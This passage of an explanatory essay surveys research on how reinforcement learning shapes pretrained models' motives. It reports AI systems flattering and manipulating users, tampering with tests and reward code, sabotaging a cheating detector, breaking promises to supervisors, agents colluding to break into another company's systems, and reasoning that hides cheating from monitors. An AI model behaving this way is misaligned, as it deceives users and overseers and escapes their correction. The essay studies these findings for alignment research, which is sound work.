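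Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a much less durable result. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on about 3,000 documents that portrayed concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. It scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated samples. The comparison also favors the documents, because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers.

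Quantity may explain why one effect lasted and the other didn't, since Tice and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much text on a model of similar size. Timing seems to matter less, because they got most of the benefit by adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining.

Neither of these tests involved much reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues did apply it to versions of a smaller Claude model with different starting points, and those trained on the constitution still did better afterward. But the rewards were for harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

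The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict what rewards will do to a given start. Its developers measured behaviors just before reinforcement learning and used a version of the replicator equation, in which the change per batch of training is proportional to:

π × *Ā*

Here π is how common a behavior is, and *Ā* is how much better than average the replies containing it score. For a behavior found in 20 percent of replies with an advantage of 0.1, the product of the two is 0.02. For one found in 1 percent with an advantage of 0.5, it is 0.005, so the common behavior changes four times as fast at first despite its smaller advantage. Measurements from before the training were enough to predict whether a kind of misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards, but the prevalence of some behaviors still changed dramatically.

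### Which cue training picks up

When two cues lead to the same reward, a model's starting point can determine which one it learns to use. In 2021 Charles Lovering, Rohan Jha, Tal Linzen and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to classify sentences by a target feature, such as whether the sentence followed a grammatical rule. In most examples, an irrelevant feature of the sentence gave the same answer.

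They thought the feature a model relied on would depend on how easily a simple classifier could extract each feature from the pretrained model's internal state, and on how many training examples separated the features. The results supported this. The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer separating examples a model needed before it used the target.

If drives work the same way, the optimist's case requires helpfulness to be easier to extract than competing motives, beyond the model simply understanding it. What people praise is probably easy to extract too. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement for competing motives in a current model.

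The closest recent experiment is in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a suggestion from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. But when at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

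This is unsurprising, because guessing among four options earns the reward 25 percent of the time, while copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns it 50 percent. Copying a letter is also much easier for a small model than working out (36 + 22) × 6. But a model that could already do such sums reliably would earn the reward less often by copying, because it would be wrong whenever the suggestion was. Training that model on the same reward could therefore weaken any habit of copying.

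### What a protective start would need

All four of Tice and colleagues' models had a pretrained starting point, but the worst chose the bad action more than five times as often as the best. Any protection from pretraining must therefore come from particular properties of the starting point.

One factor is how common the intended disposition is in the situations where developers will train and use the model. Claude behaved well in conversation but still resorted to blackmail when it had access to email, and its good conduct weakened when the character had another name. If a disposition appears in only one setting, it starts out rare in all the others, and a different disposition can develop there.

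The intended goal should also be easier for training to pick up than the cues that accompany it. Competence helps with this. A model that can find the right refund address has less to gain from using a warm tone to distract raters from a wrong address, just as a model that can multiply doesn't need a stranger's guess. When a task is beyond the model's abilities, acting on good intentions may earn no reward while a shortcut earns some. This could happen with any model if developers keep giving it harder work.

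The disposition would also have to persist when training rewards something else. This property has the least evidence, because the experiments that found lasting effects mostly followed a good start with neutral or helpful training. By the Beam equation, even a very common disposition becomes less common if replies that show it keep scoring below average. A good start can delay that decline, perhaps long enough for developers to notice and correct the faulty reward.

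## Proxy goals after reward training on pretrained models

The best-known example of a proxy goal in machine learning comes from an agent with no pretraining. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to run and jump through the levels of a simple video game and collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was correctly specified, since it had depended only on the coin, but the agent had learned to follow something that always accompanied the coin, much as our ancestors learned to seek sweetness. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

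An optimist can set this case aside because the agent had no concept of a coin before the rewards began, whereas a pretrained model can explain what a coin is and why someone might want one. If a pretrained model still goes wrong after reward training, it might have learned one of several things. Suppose it starts apologizing to every customer. It may be pursuing the raters' score and have worked out that apologies raise it. It may have come to value apologizing itself, which merely went along with good scores. Or it may be writing more like the polite clerks in its pretraining text, because the rewards made their manner more common in its output. Only the second possibility closely resembles the human sweet tooth.

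### Flattery

Mrinank Sharma, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that chatbots from several companies told users what they wanted to hear. When a user asked whether it was sure of an answer, one early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To find out why, the researchers analyzed about 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for use in training. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Training a model on those preferences therefore rewarded agreement, along with accuracy and clarity.

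But the tendency to flatter existed before the rewards, which seem to have preserved or strengthened it. A year earlier, Perez and another group of colleagues had found that large models tended to repeat a user's political opinions back to them even before any reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning did not remove this tendency. The pretraining text is an obvious source, since people who introduce themselves as conservatives or liberals online mostly get replies from people who agree with them.

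The strength can change quickly. In April 2025, an update made the model behind ChatGPT so fawning that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

A 2024 experiment suggests that training on approval can teach models to manipulate selectively, rather than simply make them more agreeable to everyone. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues rewarded models for the approval of simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when these made up only 2 percent of the users, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

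Flattery that wins approval is a poor parallel to the taste for sweetness, because approval is what the training rewarded, even though the developer intended something else. A closer parallel would be a model that kept flattering people who disliked flattery and rated it poorly.

### Cheating that spreads

Developers often reward programming work by running tests on the code. A model can then earn the reward by tampering with the tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Steering RL Training* describes a small pretrained model that could pass either by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that checked its answers. In every run it learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterward it cheated 79 percent of the time. Pretraining didn't prevent the cheating and probably made it easier,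 because a model has to know something about testing code to tamper with a test.

Again the reward was faulty, so the cheating itself is weak evidence about whether drives depart from rewards. A larger experiment gives better evidence because it measured what followed the cheating. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods could work. Once the model was cheating successfully on more than 2 percent of attempts, its misconduct began to rise on six tests, including some unrelated to programming. In one test, the model was supposed to help build a tool for detecting cheating, and it tried to weaken the tool 12 percent of the time. Misconduct did not rise in a comparison run that penalized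 cheating.

Nobody had rewarded sabotage, so what the model came to do differed from what training rewarded. In their next experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost every time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that the rewards had not simply created a drive to win by any means, because a sentence of permission should have made little difference to such a drive.

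The most likely explanation is that, in the text the model learned from, people who cheat against instructions are also dishonest in other ways. Rewarding forbidden cheating made that kind of character more prominent, whereas permitted cheating, like bluffing in poker, is not a sign of bad character. If so, the rewards strengthened a disposition the model already had, as Marks and colleagues would expect, and the harm depended on pretraining. An agent trained from random weights could have learned to cheat, but it would not have known that cheating is disreputable, so learning to cheat would not have given it a disreputable character.

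*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same spread and the same benefit from permission. Models that had permission to cheat scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat. In place of permission, the researchers then tried using invented documents to teach a model, before the reward training, that cheating is compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The model defended this view under hostile questioning and in debates, and it judged its own cheating more kindly, but the misconduct still spread. Apparently, the instruction the model had when it was rewarded mattered more than what it would say about cheating if asked. This fits the earlier point that an update strengthens whatever is active while the model writes.

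Permission may also hide some of the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for this kind of spread can leave misconduct that reappears only when something in the context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found a version of this. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, their cheating model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave in tasks where it could take actions.

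How far cheating spreads also depends on how much the model cheated before training. According to *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training models to cheat where the harm was minor raised their cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. Even without extra training, several well-known models cheated on more than half of the tasks in which cheating required both serious harm and evading oversight. But all of these tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the cheating did not have to spread very far.

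In an older experiment, from 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of misbehavior, starting with political flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. That is only about one attempt in 700, even after training in misbehavior, but nobody had ever rewarded the model for altering its reward.

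### Interest in the grader

A model whose goal is to help the user and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike whenever the score is fair. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores their work.

Researchers took saved copies from early and late in the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and trained each copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so a model could not simply imitate behavior it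 had read about. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may then recognize that it is being tested. When GPT-5.5 was given such a prompt, it recognized the test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool. It could then finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

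| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40 | 24 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87 | 9 |

The late copy's honesty had come to depend on what it thought would score well. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early copy did, so it was not simply less honest. The difference between the two columns grew from 16 points to 78. The same thing happened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

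The researchers also tested matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set various authorities against one another. Copies of o3 from later in training were more likely to follow the grader when its preference conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with European law. The models' choices changed much less when two of those other authorities conflicted, so o3 had not become more obedient in general. The effect was clear in some kinds of programming task and weak or uncertain in others, and safety training might have reduced it.

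*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which a model gave more and more weight to hints about the reward, over direct instructions, as its reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI published an example from late in the o3 training run in which the model had been told not to write code. In its private reasoning, the model considered whether anyone would find out if it did, concluded that they would, and decided to obey, so a user who saw only the answer would have seen nothing wrong.

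Later models show signs of the same interest. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

In these cases the model comes close to pursuing the reward itself, which no animal has done with fitness. Early mammals had no concept of fitness, but a pretrained model has learned about reward training and can represent the thing that scores it. Pretraining therefore removes an obstacle that evolution faced, but it does so for both the wish to do what developers want and the wish to score well.

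In the most serious incident of this kind, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and seemed to care less about stealing answers. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

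OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. They were acting on a mistaken belief about the grader, which is some evidence against the idea that rewards had merely trained them to repeat whatever scores best. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. METR mentions a general inclination to help their peers, which may have come from the many cooperative people in the pretraining text.

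We can't tell from the incident how these motives arose. OpenAI and METR left that question out of the investigation, and METR's investigators had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* puts much of the blame on the test. A large share of its tasks were impossible to solve as set, and its instructions included a threat to fail any agent that used another method. Under those conditions, even an agent that only wanted to complete its assignment had reason to think hard about the scorer.

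Google's evidence on its Gemini 4 Argon model is less dramatic. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run put pressure on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in that reasoning, while signs of cheating in the answers became 26 percent more common. The share of cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If cheating rose in proportion to these signs, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

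Training penalized certain words but still rewarded cheating, so the words disappeared and the cheating continued. This doesn't show that the model wanted to deceive anyone, but it does make models' motives harder to study, because much of the evidence about them comes from reading the models' written reasoning.

### A drive or a habit

A habit is a response to a situation, and unlike a drive, it can persist without the model seeking anything. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation so that the old response no longer brings the same result.

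A customer might tell the apologizing model that apologies infuriate her and that she will give a good rating to anyone who gets to the point. If the model has a habit of apologizing, it will probably apologize anyway. If it has a drive for approval, it will stop, because apologizing no longer wins approval. If apologizing has become a goal in itself, as eating sugar is for us, the model would find reasons to apologize, perhaps by making small mistakes on purpose. The analogy with sweetness predicts this third case, but nothing in the evidence above resembles it.

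IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* contains the case closest to a correlated cue. In one experiment, the harmful and harmless requests were written in different styles. Models learned to behave safely under test conditions but behaved unsafely elsewhere, apparently without having learned any principle of safety. Style was the cue here, as the right-hand end of the level was in the coin game. But these models used the style to decide how to act and did not try to get more of it, so they acquired a bad rule rather than a proxy drive.

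There is better evidence of a drive toward reward, or at least toward the grader's approval. The copies of o3 had never been rewarded for following the preferences in the invented documents. They changed their behavior because their beliefs changed, which is what we would expect if they were using those beliefs to pursue something. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. A model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, and nothing else. But after OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, it also followed the grader's supposed taste far more closely when choosing between two ways of writing a list, which is purely a matter of style. The average shift in its choices rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so this kind of training can leave a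 model with something much closer to a trick than a drive.

Even a strong response to beliefs about the grader doesn't show what the model ultimately wants. It might want a high score for its own sake, or it might want something else and expect a low score to get in the way, for example by leading developers to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because their method can't distinguish them while a grader is watching. The two motives would lead to different behavior if the model were certain that no grader would ever see its work. A model that wanted only the score would then have nothing to aim for, while a model with another goal would be free to pursue it.

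A lasting drive should also survive further training on other things. The misconduct in MacDiarmid and colleagues' model partly survived safety training, persisting in settings where the model could take actions. The most useful next experiment would be to track an interest in the grader through the whole training of a released model, using the same measurement at each stage. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

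One general remedy is to test models on requirements that played no part in their training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, turn this into a measurement. They treat what a developer wants as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test situations and its own threshold for an acceptable result. Training uses a sample of these requirements. The quantity to estimate is:

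*G* = *R*(all requirements) − *R*(training requirements)

Here *R* is the average of the squared amounts by which a model misses the thresholds, and a requirement that it meets counts as zero. Suppose a parcel company trains a model on politeness, speed and correct grammar, and the model meets all three requirements, so the second term is zero. If the model also meets fresh requirements, such as giving the right refund address, *G* is close to zero. If *G* is large, success in training was misleading. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many fresh requirements are enough for an estimate of a given accuracy, and they point out that a model can fail this test without intending to deceive.

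This would catch the coin agent immediately, because "collect a coin in the middle of the level" is a new requirement. It works less well on a model that can guess what is being tested. If such a model infers that a new test is about refund addresses, it will get the address right in order to score well, and *G* will be small even though the model has a proxy goal.

### Faults that developers can correct

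An optimist could argue that these problems are fixable, since in nearly every case the reward was faulty and people could change it once they noticed. OpenAI withdrew the fawning update within days. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for cheating kept it from spreading to other bad behavior, and a sentence telling the model that cheating was allowed mostly did the same. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways to stop its small model from cheating, including monitors that detect a cheat and reduce the reward. The worst examples come from models without safety training, or from a test full of impossible tasks.

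Pessimists draw on the same experiments. All of these models were pretrained, and none needed to develop a new drive from scratch. Flattery was present before reward training, cheating came easily, and the pretraining text already contained disreputable characters. If reinforcement learning only reweights existing dispositions, as optimists say, then reweighting is enough to produce a model that seeks approval or tries to satisfy the grader. Optimists can therefore be right about the mechanism but wrong to find it reassuring.

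I think these readings conflict less than they seem to. The first is about how a fault responds once someone has seen it, and the second is about whether the fault arises. They do conflict over faults that are hard to see, and there the pessimist has the stronger case. A penalty for cheating teaches honesty only if the monitor catches most of the cheating. Otherwise, it also teaches the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Google's small run shows how easily training against the visible signs of a fault can remove those signs without fixing the behavior. A model that pursues whatever the grader rewards is even harder to correct by changing the reward, because it will pursue the new reward too.

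### Byrnes on the amount of reinforcement learning

Steve Byrnes, whose theory of the brain's reward circuits appeared earlier, accepts that pretraining makes today's models safer. A pretrained model roughly imitates the people in its training text, including their scruples. But reinforcement learning selects actions that worked, whether or not any person would have approved of them. Byrnes argues that as models get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning and fewer from imitation, pretraining gives us less reason to expect them to be safe.

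The worked example of reweighting shows how this could happen without any change in the rewards. A wish to help that starts out common eventually loses to a much rarer wish to please the raters if the rarer wish earns slightly more reward. The head start delayed this by several hundred rounds, and a developer who trains for longer uses it up. The o3 experiment is consistent with this, since the model's interest in the grader grew over a single training run. Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow further as companies scale up reinforcement learning.

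Other things matter besides the amount of training. If a developer keeps the penalty for moving away from the starting model, further training approaches a fixed compromise between that model and the reward, so the starting model continues to influence the result. If the wish to help earns at least as much reward as its rivals, more training doesn't weaken it. Reinforcement learning also may not yet determine the behavior that people care about most. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes how safely Gemini behaves mainly to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates sample replies. But Byrnes's argument is about a trend, so he could accept that finding about a current model and still expect a different one later.

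### Carlsmith on strange motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, questions whether proxies matter as much as both sides assume. In a 2025 essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he grants Yudkowsky and Soares that a trained model's motives could be very strange, but he thinks such a model can still follow instructions safely in the situations it actually meets. In his view, its values would need to be exactly right only if we meant to give it unlimited power and let it do as it liked. If we only want it to work for us, it has to meet the much lower standard of not seizing power when it has the chance.

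Suppose a parcel company's model valued apologies for their own sake. It might fill the world with wronged customers to produce more apologies if it had the power to do so, but in a complaints department it would only be slightly tiresome. Its motive would become dangerous only if it also made large-scale plans, had some chance of carrying them out, and had nothing else in its character to stop it.

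However, the situations a model faces change. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to work alone on narrow problems, but within days hundreds of them were attacking another company together. Developers can't test a model with a real opportunity to seize power, so they have to infer from its behavior in smaller matters whether it would refrain. That inference is safer for some motives than for others. If a model's goal is apologies, it gains nothing from deceiving its testers unless it is planning far ahead. A model whose goal is a high score has a reason to deceive them whenever the test is imperfect, and controlling the grader, if it ever could, would be the surest way to achieve that goal.
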